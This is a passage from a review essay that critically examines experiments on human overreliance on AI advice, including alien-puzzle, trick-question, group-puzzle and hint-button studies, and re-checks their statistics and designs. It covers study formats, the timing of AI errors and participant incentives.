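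It's also unclear how the scores treat withheld advice. The paper defines accuracy relative to AI as the participant's average accuracy minus "the average accuracy of the AI assistance they were shown", but gives no rule for puzzles where no advice was shown. If the AI's average covers only the advice shown, it is (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.875 for overreliers under the personalised policy. Their own accuracy would then average about 0.9, far above that of the not-overreliers who had AI-before throughout, which is hard to believe. More likely, the AI's average includes the withheld recommendations and is about 0.70, which would put these overreliers' accuracy at about 0.73.

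On that reading, the improvement doesn't require better judgement. Someone who copied every recommendation shown and guessed at random when none was shown would average 0.76, compared with 0.70 under AI-before throughout. That gain of 0.06 is the same size as the gap between overreliers under the two policies.

The experiment also does not show that the software needed to classify people, since a system that can detect its own wrong advice could withhold it from everyone. When wrong advice was withheld from not-overreliers, they were about as accurate as with the policy meant for them, took 40 seconds per puzzle instead of 51, and rated the AI as significantly more helpful. If everyone had received this policy, the average advantage over the AI would have been about 0.06, compared with 0.04 for the personalised policy.

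### How early experience changes a person's strategy

Some of the 2025 results count against treating overreliance as a fixed property. For example, not-overreliers accepted more plainly wrong advice after a shorter period of mixed assistance, as described in the previous section.

Swaroop and colleagues inferred people's strategies by looking separately at how they responded to the two kinds of faulty advice. Someone who only checks whether a recommended medicine works, without looking for a better one, will accept second-best medicines and reject wrong ones. In the first experiment, not-overreliers followed this pattern in the second half of the session, accepting about 58 per cent of second-best recommendations and 22 per cent of wrong ones, whichever policy they had by then. In the second experiment, those who kept the random mix did much the same (55 and 18 per cent). Those who moved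 early to the personalised policy varied far more. Some checked the advice, some copied it, and some ignored it and were much slower than everyone else.

The comparison between experiments is flawed because they classified people differently, so the second may have put more real overreliers in the wrong group. The comparison within the second experiment is flawed because people with the random mix saw some of the wrong advice after answering, which makes it easier to reject. But each flaw affects only one comparison, and both comparisons point the same way.

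Under the policy that withheld wrong advice, not-overreliers accepted 61 per cent of the second-best recommendations they saw, compared with 51 per cent under the personalised policy. Copying the AI did them little harm, since its advice was never plainly wrong. If a software company measured these people's reliance at the end of the session, the result would partly reflect the software they had used.

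### Personality gives little help

If overreliance were a lasting trait, it might be linked to other traits that psychologists can measure with a questionnaire. Swaroop's team tested this in three samples by measuring the Big Five personality traits and need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the last experiment they added actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider opinions other than one's own.

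| Trait | Second 2024 experiment | 2025, 147 people | 2025, 526 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | Lower in overreliers without timers (p = 0.10) | Lower (p = 0.038) | Lower (p = 0.13) |
| Neuroticism | Lower (p = 0.07 without timers, 0.16 with) | Not significant | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Openness | Not significant | Lower (p = 0.020) | Not significant |
| Agreeableness | Not significant | Not significant | Higher (p = 0.022) |
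| Actively open-minded thinking | Not measured | Not measured | Lower (p < 0.001) |

Both papers also report values labelled "r", but several of them can't be correlations. Among the 147 people, the value for need for cognition is −0.41, with a p-value of 0.038. A correlation of that size in 147 people would have a p-value below one in a million. If the p-value is right, the correlation is about −0.17, which is too weak to classify individuals.

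With six or seven traits tested each time, a few p-values of 0.02 or 0.04 could arise by chance. The results for neuroticism and open-minded thinking are stronger, but the neuroticism result was absent in one of the three samples and the open-minded thinking result needs repeating. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that alien puzzles are enough like a game to engage even people who don't usually enjoy thinking hard, and that their short questionnaires measured the traits imprecisely.

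Findings on need for cognition also conflict. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found no significant correlation between overreliance and need for cognition, programming skill, or general trust in AI. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments in which people who enjoy thinking and people with higher fluid intelligence rejected faulty advice more often. For agreeableness, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points in the opposite direction from the 526-person experiment, since its more agreeable participants tended to stay with an expert's opinion when an AI argued against it. The difference in tasks may explain this conflict, because agreeable people who defer to others had only the AI to defer to on the alien puzzle but could defer to the expert in *Personalized to Persuade*.

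Two studies measured reliance without separating right advice from wrong. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people's attitudes and habits were related to how often they asked for advice, but hardly at all to how much they followed it. In the two experiments in *Who Listens to AI?* (2026), people who were more anxious about close relationships took more advice from an AI but not from a human. Neither study shows that these people are worse at spotting bad advice.

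How people approach the task on the day may matter more than personality. In both 2025 experiments, overreliers reported afterwards that they had put in less effort and felt they had less choice about doing the task. In the student study, trust in the chatbot after the task correlated with overreliance at 0.44, but no measure taken beforehand correlated with it. Since people answered these questions after the task, what they reported may be as much a result of copying the AI as a cause of it.

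*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured trust during the task and found more overreliance when trust was high, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.78. But it pooled everyone's decisions at each level of trust, so these correlations don't distinguish changes in a person's trust from stable differences in trust between people.

### Other days and other tasks

A person can behave consistently for 20 minutes because of a lasting trait, a bad night's sleep, or a strategy adopted on the third puzzle. To tell these apart, researchers need to test the same people on another day, and preferably on another task. Swaroop and colleagues expect overreliance to vary with the task and the day, and call it a "quality" to distinguish it from a trait. Raees and Papangelis list change over time among the field's less explored questions.

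The closest test of stability across days involved a human adviser. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, had 39 people bet on 153 lotteries and repeat the task two weeks later. For each bet, participants saw a chart of the true odds and a video of an adviser who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. The researchers measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gets the same score twice and near 0 if a person's two scores are no more alike than scores from two different people. The correlation was below 0.5 for how often people followed the advice and 0.61 for accuracy.

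Karvelis and colleagues also investigated why stability was low. They fitted a model of learning to each person's choices, then simulated people whose tendencies never changed. Some of the model's measures were unreliable even in the simulation, so noise explains part of the instability. Others were reliable in the simulation but had poor reliability in the real retest, which suggests that people had changed. Participants followed the advice more in the second session, but this shared shift explained very little of the instability. The researchers suspect passing states such as mood, motivation and energy, but they didn't measure them. With 39 people, all these estimates are imprecise.

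Behaviour in a task can be much more stable than this. In *Boosting Serotonin Increases Information Gathering by Reducing Subjective Cognitive Costs*, the amount of information people gathered before deciding had an intraclass correlation of 0.92 over seven days. Checking an AI's advice is also information gathering, so it could be equally stable, but the study didn't involve advice.

Most studies of AI advice that go beyond one session or one task have not tested whether the same people overrely each time. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* covers six studies of credit rating with three sessions each. People's initial estimates moved closer to the AI's as they gained experience. This average change could happen whether or not the most reliant people in the first session were still the most reliant in the third. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026)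 describes a reliance questionnaire by Hou and colleagues, who checked it on 1,173 responses from a second problem-solving activity. Their check supports using the questionnaire for more than one activity, but the questionnaire measures what people report about themselves, not whether they accept wrong answers.

Consistency across tasks would not establish a trait either. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks, but people carried their opinion of it from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. These beliefs were also the main predictor of whether people accepted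 the AI's answers. A person who relied heavily on the AI in all three tasks might therefore just have had a good first experience with it. A lasting disposition probably plays some part, since people more inclined to trust automation in general started with higher expectations.

Researchers could separate the two by giving people a different AI for each task and holding the tasks days apart. They would also need to give each person far more faulty recommendations than most studies do. With 12 per session, as in the hurried alien puzzles, the correlation between two days would reach only about 0.8 even if nobody had changed.

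## Other puzzle experiments: varying advice by trial, and testing before and after AI

A dozen wrong recommendations per person are more than enough to estimate how wrong advice affects people on average if many people take part, though they are too few to learn much about any one person. The experimenter can randomize whether the AI is right separately for each person and question. Each question then comes with right advice for some people and wrong advice for others, and nearly everyone gets some of each, so differences in difficulty and skill largely cancel out.

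Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used this design in three experiments with 1,372 people, who gave 9,593 answers in all. They were looking for "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

### Trick questions and a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Everyone answered seven trick questions adapted from the cognitive reflection test and reworded to make them less familiar. Participants with AI could open a chat with GPT-4o inside the survey and were free to ignore its advice. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer on about half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each with a short justification.

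In all three experiments, whether the advice was right varied within people, and a second factor varied between them. In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 238 people had AI and 121 did not. In the second, with 485 people, everyone had AI, and about half had a 30-second limit on each question. In the third, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. In the second and third experiments, one randomly placed question came without AI, as a baseline.

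The table shows the percentage of right answers in the first and third experiments. The last column covers only questions where people opened the chat.

| | No AI | Right advice | Wrong advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 79.8 |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 80.0 |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 57.7 |

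The 40-point gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice in the first experiment is the best evidence here, because chance decided which kind a person got. The gap includes questions on which people never opened the chat, so it measures the effect of having this chatbot available. The paper describes right answers as "over 16 times greater" with right advice in the pooled data, but that figure is an odds ratio, adjusted for differences between people and questions. In percentage terms, people in the first experiment were right a little more than twice as often with right advice as with wrong advice.

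### How many right answers the wrong advice cost

People who opened the chat followed four out of five wrong answers, but this overstates the harm the advice did. People without AI got more than half of the questions wrong, so much of the agreement could be accidental, as with the bat and ball.

The published percentages allow a rough correction. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 points across all questions. If an unopened chat window has no effect, the whole loss must come from the 52.8 per cent of questions on which people opened it:

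14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points.

So for every 100 times people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 times but lost only about 27 right answers on balance. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would probably have been wrong without it. The same calculation for right advice gives a gain of 25.2 / 0.544 ≈ 46 points.

Shaw and Nave classify what happened each time a participant opened the chat and got wrong advice. Across the experiments, participants followed the advice 73.2 per cent of the time, which Shaw and Nave class as cognitive surrender. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7 per cent of the time, classed as "cognitive offloading", the strategic use of a tool to help one's own reasoning. The other 7.1 per cent of the time, they rejected it but still answered incorrectly.

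The answers alone are not enough to support these labels. Someone who reached the tempting answer before seeing the chatbot give the same one counts as having surrendered, and someone who ignored the chatbot and worked out the answer alone counts as having offloaded. People did follow right advice more often than wrong advice (92.7 and 79.8 per cent in the first experiment), so at least some of them were checking it.

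*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* also proposes a broader theory that AI becomes a third system of thought beside intuition and deliberation. Its experiments don't test what is special about AI, because no group got the same answers from another person or a printed answer key. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the narrower point that Shaw and Nave did not test whether a chatbot's human-like features cause the behaviour. Shaw and Nave list using only one type of task and one session among their limitations.

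### Time limits, bonuses and feedback

The 30-second limit made people less accurate, but it didn't measurably make them accept more bad advice. They followed 74.6 per cent of the wrong answers they saw without the limit and 72.3 per cent with it. People under time pressure in Swaroop's AI-before groups did accept more bad advice. A likely reason for the difference is that the red box on the alien puzzle takes almost no time to read, whereas asking a chatbot uses up some of the 30 seconds.

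On average, right advice did not reduce the effect of time pressure. When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments without splitting people up, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on questions without AI and on questions with right advice. They conclude that right advice "buffered" the effect of time pressure because of a comparison between people who used the chat more and less often. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy on questions with right advice was 9 points lower with the time limit. Among people who opened it once or never, accuracy over all their questions was 17 or 18 points lower. But people chose how often to open the chat, and the time limit may have affected that choice. For example, a slow reader might have used the chat several times without the limit and not at all with it.

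Bonuses and feedback had a clearer effect. They more than doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, and people also followed right advice slightly more. In Guo's framework this is better discrimination, not just a general loss of trust in the chatbot. Because the bonus and the feedback came together, it is unclear which of them worked. The feedback also let people learn how bad the chatbot was, so someone who found out that they had copied two wrong answers had good reason to be careful with the third.

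Even so, the bonus and feedback did not make wrong advice less harmful compared with working alone. Without them, people were 12 points less accurate with wrong advice than with no AI. With them, the gap was 19 points, because accuracy improved more without AI than with wrong advice. The increase from 12 to 19 could easily be chance, since each person answered only one question without AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also found an effect of wrong advice that persisted when people had an incentive to be accurate.

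### Confidence and trust

In the first experiment, people with AI rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100, and people without it at 65.3. Some of this difference was justified, because people with AI got about 51 per cent of the questions right, averaged over right and wrong advice, which was about 5 points more than people without it. But their confidence was almost 12 points higher, and it did not fall measurably when more of the advice they got was wrong.

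The PsyPost article mentioned in the previous section's discussion of personality covers these same experiments, but the paper's results are more mixed than the article suggests. In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking opened the chat less often (p = 0.019), but once they had opened it, they were not measurably better at rejecting wrong answers (p = 0.41). A link between enjoying thinking and rejecting wrong answers did appear when Shaw and Nave pooled all the data.

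Trust in AI was a stronger predictor. In the first experiment, a person one standard deviation higher in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so here too their trust may partly result from copying the AI.

### What a first answer adds

Shaw and Nave recorded people's answers only after they could consult the chatbot. A first answer, given beforehand, shows who abandoned a right answer because of the AI's advice. It also shows how well people do without help, and therefore whether they judge their ability accurately.

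*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied whether people who overrate themselves ignore good advice. The researchers looked in particular for the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the people who do worst at a task overestimate themselves. Their 249 participants read short paragraphs and answered multiple-choice questions about the logic, with advice from an AI. People who overestimated their performance relied on the AI significantly less than others and lost points by rejecting correct advice.

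This is the opposite of the problem in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but the two findings are compatible. He et al. looked at how people judge their own ability, which affects whether they take advice, while Shaw and Nave measured how sure people felt after having access to the AI.

He and colleagues then used a tutorial to try to correct how people judged their own performance. It gave participants the right answers to questions they had got wrong, and explained why those answers were right and their own were not. People's estimates of their performance became much more accurate, but the effect on reliance was less clear. The paper's abstract describes the tutorial as highly effective at improving appropriate reliance among people who had overestimated themselves, while the introduction calls the improvement in reliance and performance limited and not statistically significant. People who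 had underestimated themselves did significantly worse after the tutorial. The researchers suspect that these people learned they were better than they had thought, and then overrated themselves relative to the AI. Explanations of the AI's reasoning had no obvious benefit.

Regression to the mean could produce some of this pattern without any tutorial. Suppose a participant gets four out of six questions right on average and always guesses that she got four. If she gets two in an unlucky first round, the researchers classify her as overestimating herself. In the next round she will probably get about four, so she will seem to have improved and become more realistic. If she instead got six in a lucky first round, she would seem to have underestimated herself and would then probably appear to get worse. To measure the tutorial's effect, researchers have to compare people who took it with people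 who misjudged themselves just as much but didn't take it.

### Puzzles solved alone and in groups

In Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, the first answer is only one of several that the researchers collected on the way to a final decision. Their participants were 46 master's students, of whom 22 worked alone with an AI and the rest in teams of four. They had three minutes for each of 19 puzzles, which included number sequences, deductions and anagrams. Everyone spent the first minute answering individually. The remaining two minutes depended on the condition:

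- people working alone saw the AI's advice and gave a final answer
- "AI-first" teams saw the advice, then discussed the puzzle for two minutes
- "group-first" teams discussed it for a minute and gave a team answer, then saw the advice and had another minute to decide.

The AI was simulated, and 13 of its 19 answers (68 per cent) were right. People working alone gave the right final answer 69 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for group-first teams and 79 per cent for AI-first teams. None of the three was significantly better than the AI by itself.

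Natali and colleagues conclude that groups still outperform individuals, even individuals with AI. The difference between all the teams and the people working alone is about 8 percentage points. Even if every answer counts as an independent piece of evidence, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The answers aren't independent, since everyone solved the same 19 puzzles and there were only a few teams. (The text gives six, but the test statistics imply seven, three of them AI-first.)

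The extra answer from the group-first teams is the most informative part of the experiment. The researchers combined each team's individual answers from before the discussion, giving more weight to confident members. These combined answers contained 38 errors across the four teams. The count fell to 32 after discussion and 19 after the AI's advice, so discussion removed 6 errors and the stage with the AI removed 13. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that talking to peers is the most powerful way to improve performance, although the teams also had another minute to talk while they considered the advice. In the AI-first teams, the advice and the discussion came together, so no one can separate their effects.

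The paper also describes the AI as a "performance leveler", because people and teams with low scores before the advice gained the most from it. The correlation between the first score and the gain was −0.55. But a gain is the final score minus the first score, so an unlucky first score makes the gain larger. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of r, then

correlation between first score and gain = −√((1 − r)/2).

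With r = 0.4 this gives −0.55, even though the scores are no closer together than before. Natali and colleagues also report that the spread of scores narrowed, which is better evidence of levelling. Some narrowing is unavoidable when people of different abilities start copying the same AI.

The order of the AI's errors also matters. Every participant saw the same sequence, in which the AI's first nine answers were all right, because the team wanted participants to trust it, and six of its last ten were wrong. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when an adviser with a perfect record suddenly becomes unreliable and they may also be getting tired. Shaw and Nave's experiments avoid this by randomizing the order, but that gives people no initial reason to trust the AI.

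### How giving a first answer can change reliance

Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice can change how much they rely on it. He et al. cite an experiment by Buçinca et al. that used this as one of three techniques for reducing overreliance. Someone who has already worked on a puzzle is better able to notice that the advice is wrong, but may also be reluctant to give up their own answer when the advice is right.

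Natali's group-first teams may have had that second problem. They were less likely than AI-first teams to abandon a right answer because of wrong advice, but more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. Natali and colleagues suspect that the early discussion made teams less willing to change their answers. They also note that these teams had only one minute to consider the advice, while AI-first teams had two. Another weakness of the comparison is that "first answer" means the team's joint decision in one condition and a weighted combination of individual answers in the other.

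Everyone in Natali's study answered alone before seeing any advice, so the study can't show how people would have behaved if they hadn't. The alien experiments are more useful here because Swaroop and colleagues randomly assigned people to AI-before or AI-after.

### When the lasting effect is the thing to measure

Carryover is a problem in most within-subjects experiments, but researchers who study learning want to measure it. For example, they might test how well people solve puzzles alone after using an AI for 20 minutes. The same person can't go through both the AI and no-AI conditions, because they can't unlearn what they learned in the first. Researchers therefore have to vary AI access between people.

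They can still test each person before and after. The test beforehand shows whether the groups started out equal, and it can make the comparison more precise, depending on how the researchers use it. Let σ² be the variance of people's scores, the same in both tests, and ρ the correlation between the two tests. The relevant variance for each person is

- σ² if the researchers compare only the scores afterwards
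- 2σ²(1 − ρ) if they compare gains, meaning the score afterwards minus the score before
- σ²(1 − ρ²) if they compare scores afterwards with a regression that adjusts for the score before.

With a correlation of 0.4, these come to 1.00, 1.20 and 0.84 times σ². Comparing gains is less precise here than comparing final scores alone, because subtracting the noisy first score adds its noise to the result. Gains are more precise only when the correlation is above 0.5. The regression is at least as precise as either method at any correlation.

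Testing the same people twice without a control group would be badly misleading, because people get much better at these puzzles with practice. In one of the two studies below, the 75 people who never used AI improved from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects per minute.

### Two experiments with hints on request

In both ordering-puzzle studies by Wu's team, participants solved puzzles alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to an AI, then alone again for about 8 minutes. They had two attempts at each puzzle. After the first, they learned how many of the six objects were in the right place, and they saw the solution before moving on. Some objects carried marks that hinted at their position, so people could learn a shortcut that worked across puzzles. The main measure was the number of correctly placed objects per minute, which combines speed and accuracy.

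In both studies, people could ask the AI for hints, which were always correct. In the study described earlier, with 132 people, Wu and colleagues varied the size of the hint (one position or three) and let people ask once per puzzle. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, with 124 people, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for each hint (0.1 or 0.18 points). Each hint revealed one position, and people could ask for as many as they liked.

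The table gives the randomised comparisons with the groups that had no AI.

| Type of access | While AI was available | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|
| One position per hint, one hint per puzzle | No extra improvement | Lower rate (p = 0.08) |
| Three positions per hint, one hint per puzzle | Higher rate (p < 0.10) | No significant difference |
| Unlimited hints at 0.1 points | – | Rate had risen by 1.32, compared with 1.95 (one-sided p < 0.10) |
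| Unlimited hints at 0.18 points | – | Rate had risen by 1.66, compared with 1.95 |

None of these differences is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The third row uses a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers expected and so halves the p-value. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2. The published statistics imply that the price study would have needed about 200 people in each group, instead of about 40, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

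The price study was also meant to show what happens when people use AI more, but it isn't certain that the lower price made them use it more. On average, people asked for 6.67 hints at the low price and 3.33 at the high one. However, individuals varied so much that this difference too has a one-sided p-value between 0.05 and 0.10.

The strongest randomised result is that people who had paid the low price for AI hints solved puzzles more slowly after losing access. They took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds in the group without AI (p = 0.01) and 87 seconds in the high-price group (p < 0.01). Accuracy was practically the same in all three groups. The researchers made several comparisons, so a p-value of 0.01 is weaker evidence of a real effect than it would be in a study with a single planned test.

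The results of the hint-size study are harder to attribute simply to too much help. People who could see three positions did about as well afterwards as people without AI, while those who could see only one seemed to do worse. Seeing one position may interrupt someone's reasoning without helping much, but chance is just as good an explanation.

Wu and colleagues also suggest that large hints widen the gap between strong and weak solvers. After the AI was removed, the more able half of the large-hint group outperformed the less able half by 2.56 objects per minute (p < 0.01). In the group without AI, the gap was 1.46 (p = 0.06), with a standard error of about 0.8. If the large-hint gap is about as precise, the difference between the two gaps is only about the size of its own standard error, so it provides little evidence of widening.

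Both studies also excluded some people whose reported AI use didn't match the logs. Such a mismatch is more likely among people who had access to AI, so excluding them could have made the groups slightly different even though assignment was random.

### People who chose to use AI more

The more striking results in these studies compare people by how much they chose to use the AI. In the hint-size study, Wu's team matched each of 24 heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40 per cent of puzzles, with someone who never asked and had done about equally well in the first test. In the final test, the heavy users took 116 seconds per puzzle and the non-users 78. Heavy users placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, and non-users 4.99. Both differences were significant (p < 0.01). A similar comparison of 36 light users with matched non-users found no difference in speed, and slightly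 higher accuracy for the light users (p = 0.08).

Matching makes this comparison fairer but not equivalent to random assignment. The first test required only four puzzles, so luck affected the scores a lot. Suppose heavy users are weaker solvers on the whole. Matching people with equal scores would then often pair a heavy user who had a lucky first test with a non-user who had an unlucky one. In the final test the luck would even out, and the heavy users would do worse even if the hints had no effect on learning. People may also have asked for more hints because they were bored, tired or confused, any of which could slow them down later.

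The price study has the same limitation. People who asked for at least one hint reached 3.42 objects per minute in the final test, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked. Those who never asked include everyone in the group without AI and 33 people who had access but didn't use it.

Wu and colleagues then used a statistical model to examine how people's use of hints related to learning. For each puzzle, they calculated the share of time a person spent working alone before asking for the first hint. People with a higher share improved more. Once the model controlled for that share and for initial ability, the number of hints people asked for was not related to improvement. This fits the idea that hints do harm only when they replace a person's own thinking. But people chose how long to work before asking, and someone who is beginning to understand the puzzles can go longer without help.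 A researcher could test the idea directly by locking the hint button for the first minute of each puzzle for a randomly chosen half of participants.

The hint button is also a narrow model of AI help. It reveals part of the answer but not how to find it, whereas a chatbot can explain a method. Wu's team cites a chess study by Poulidis and colleagues in which the effects of AI help depended on whether it told players what to do or directed their attention.

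### Assisted scores as a guide to one's own ability

Success with an AI can mislead people about what they can do without one. In the price study, Wu and colleagues predicted each person's final score from their score during the middle 20 minutes. On average, the prediction was too high by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had used hints and too low by 0.15 for people who hadn't. The errors of a line fitted to everyone average out to zero, so a prediction that is too high for one group must be too low for the other. The meaningful number is the difference between the groups, 0.37 objects per minute, or about a tenth of the typical final score.

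Users may not notice the difference. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to answer 20 logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT. They scored about 3 points higher than an earlier population that had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. People were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so some of the 3-point gain may come from differences between them. The overestimate is more reliable because it compares each person's guess with their actual score. But people often overestimate themselves on reasoning tests when they work alone, so showing that AI caused the overestimate would require a comparison group without AI.

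## How the format of a study changes reliance

Experimenters have to decide how many questions to ask, when the AI will make its mistakes, how much to pay participants and whom to exclude. Each of these decisions can raise or lower the overreliance that a study reports.

### Long series of similar decisions

People who make the same kind of decision dozens of times in a row may stop paying attention. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) lists experiments that found overreliance, each with a series of 20 to 50 tasks. Many real users of AI advice never face such a series, so the team wondered whether the format caused some of the overreliance.

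Participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. A simple statistical model's prediction appeared above each biography, and some participants also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted in colour. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction per block and the order shuffled, so the team could track overreliance from block to block.

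Some participants did all 50 biographies in one sitting. Others received one block at a time through WhatsApp, with at least an hour between blocks. Within each schedule, some people had explanations and others didn't, which made four groups. Everyone earned a €10 voucher, and the most accurate could win another €5. After removing drop-outs and invalid entries, the team had 47 people, about 12 per group.

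If long series make people complacent, overreliance should rise as the series goes on, and short sessions should reduce it. Overreliance did rise in the single sitting, where the share of people who accepted the wrong prediction grew by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last (p = 0.001). The time people spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

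The second prediction failed. People in the short sessions also sped up, and those given explanations also overrelied more as they went on. Overreliance fell slightly in the short sessions without explanations, but Zhang and colleagues advise caution about this decrease because the groups were small and the data noisy.

They also report that people with short sessions overrelied significantly more on average (p < 0.001). That p-value comes from a regression on block averages, which treats ten averages from the same dozen people as independent. When the team instead compared each participant's overall overreliance rate, the two schedules didn't differ significantly (p = 0.21).

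Zhang and colleagues leave their main question open. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short-session schedule may have been just as tiresome as the long one. People may also come to trust an AI more over time however the tasks are arranged, which would also be a problem for real systems.

In these data, the length of the series can explain only a small part of people's acceptance of wrong predictions. The first block is in effect a very short study, and about 47 per cent of people in the single sitting already accepted its wrong prediction. The average over all ten blocks was about 53 per cent, so the rise during the series accounts for only 6 or 7 points of that average. Some of the rest is probably accidental agreement, since a biography that misleads the model may also mislead people.

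As the series went on, people relied on the AI more and checked less, which probably raised their scores. Their overall agreement with its predictions, right and wrong, rose by about 11 points. Since four out of five predictions were right, agreement with the right ones must have risen by about 10 points. Per 100 biographies, that is a gain of 8 correct answers, compared with a loss of perhaps 3 from accepting more wrong predictions.

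### When the AI's errors come

In the alien experiments, the AI's first two recommendations were always right. Without this rule, each would have had a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, so 64 per cent of participants would have seen at least one error in the first two puzzles and 16 per cent would have seen two. Their opinions of the AI would have depended partly on luck, which would have added noise to every comparison.

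There is good reason to expect first impressions to matter. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) refers to an earlier experiment by the same team, in which good and bad first impressions affected how people relied on a system and how they thought it worked. Two later papers compare early errors with late ones:

- *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which an early error reduced reliance substantially and persistently, while a late one had a smaller and temporary effect. When people had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing no longer mattered significantly.
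- Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, but reliance fell only after early ones. Both recovered.

Both papers found that early errors do more damage, but they differ on whether the damage lasts. Control over the final answer might explain the difference, because Kahr's participants made their own judgement first and then chose how far to move towards the advice. People solving alien puzzles can also ignore any recommendation, so an early error might put them off the advice only briefly.

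Deliberately showing people an AI's weaknesses can have a similar effect. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people critically examine an AI's performance, hoping to teach them when to rely on it. In their study of 234 people, the exercise instead reduced reliance, and the researchers suspect this was because people saw the AI's weaknesses early. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues set an AI's error rate at 10, 30 or 50 per cent for 577 people making diagrams, and people who saw more errors used it less.

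An AI's error can only damage trust if people notice it. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that after following advice that made their answer worse, people gave the AI's advice less weight on the next task. But in many puzzle studies, participants never learn which answers were wrong.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. The chatbot argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, which was about a question the student had been unsure of, it always argued against the student's answer.

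In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95 per cent of those whose chatbot had always been right switched to its answer, compared with 80 per cent when it had been right half the time and 61 per cent when it had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance, given how unsure the students were. In the second experiment, another 128 students got no feedback, and a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

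The alien experiments also gave no feedback after the practice puzzles. Participants could only discover an early error by working through the rules, so such errors would mainly have reduced reliance among those who checked the advice. Ensuring that the first two recommendations are correct therefore probably raises measured reliance most among careful participants.

The rule of starting with two good recommendations also makes an experiment less likely to reveal a possible drawback of better layouts. If a new layout makes errors much easier to see and the AI makes a mistake in the first minute, people using that layout may notice the mistake and then ignore an assistant that would have helped them, while people using the old layout keep using it. Real software can fail on the first day, and the experimenter could study that by giving a random half of participants a faulty recommendation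 first.

To keep the AI's average at 0.70, the experimenters also have to make its later recommendations worse. In a session of 20 puzzles, two perfect early recommendations leave an average of 12/18, or 0.67, for the rest. This drop is small compared with the one in Natali's group experiment.

### What participants earn by being right

Many researchers use money to make participants take an invented decision seriously. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers, published up to late 2023, in which online workers made decisions with an AI. Researchers offered base pay in 83 of them and bonuses in 52, usually without explaining how they chose the amounts. In 36 papers, researchers gave the incentives a purpose, such as simulating stakes. Only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results, and only 5 covered what researchers told participants about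 the pay.

The rule for awarding a bonus can matter as much as the amount. One study in the review paid $5 to anyone whose accuracy was above 65 per cent. On the alien puzzles, where the AI averages 70 per cent accuracy, that rule would reward people for copying every recommendation. Another paid 5 cents for each right answer and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one. A third told participants that at least the top half would receive $2, but eventually paid it to everyone.

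Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers first decide what behaviour they want to encourage, then set a fair base pay and design a bonus that encourages it. They also recommend asking participants afterwards whether the pay seemed fair and motivating, and considering how it may have influenced the results. The paper includes a template for reporting these decisions.

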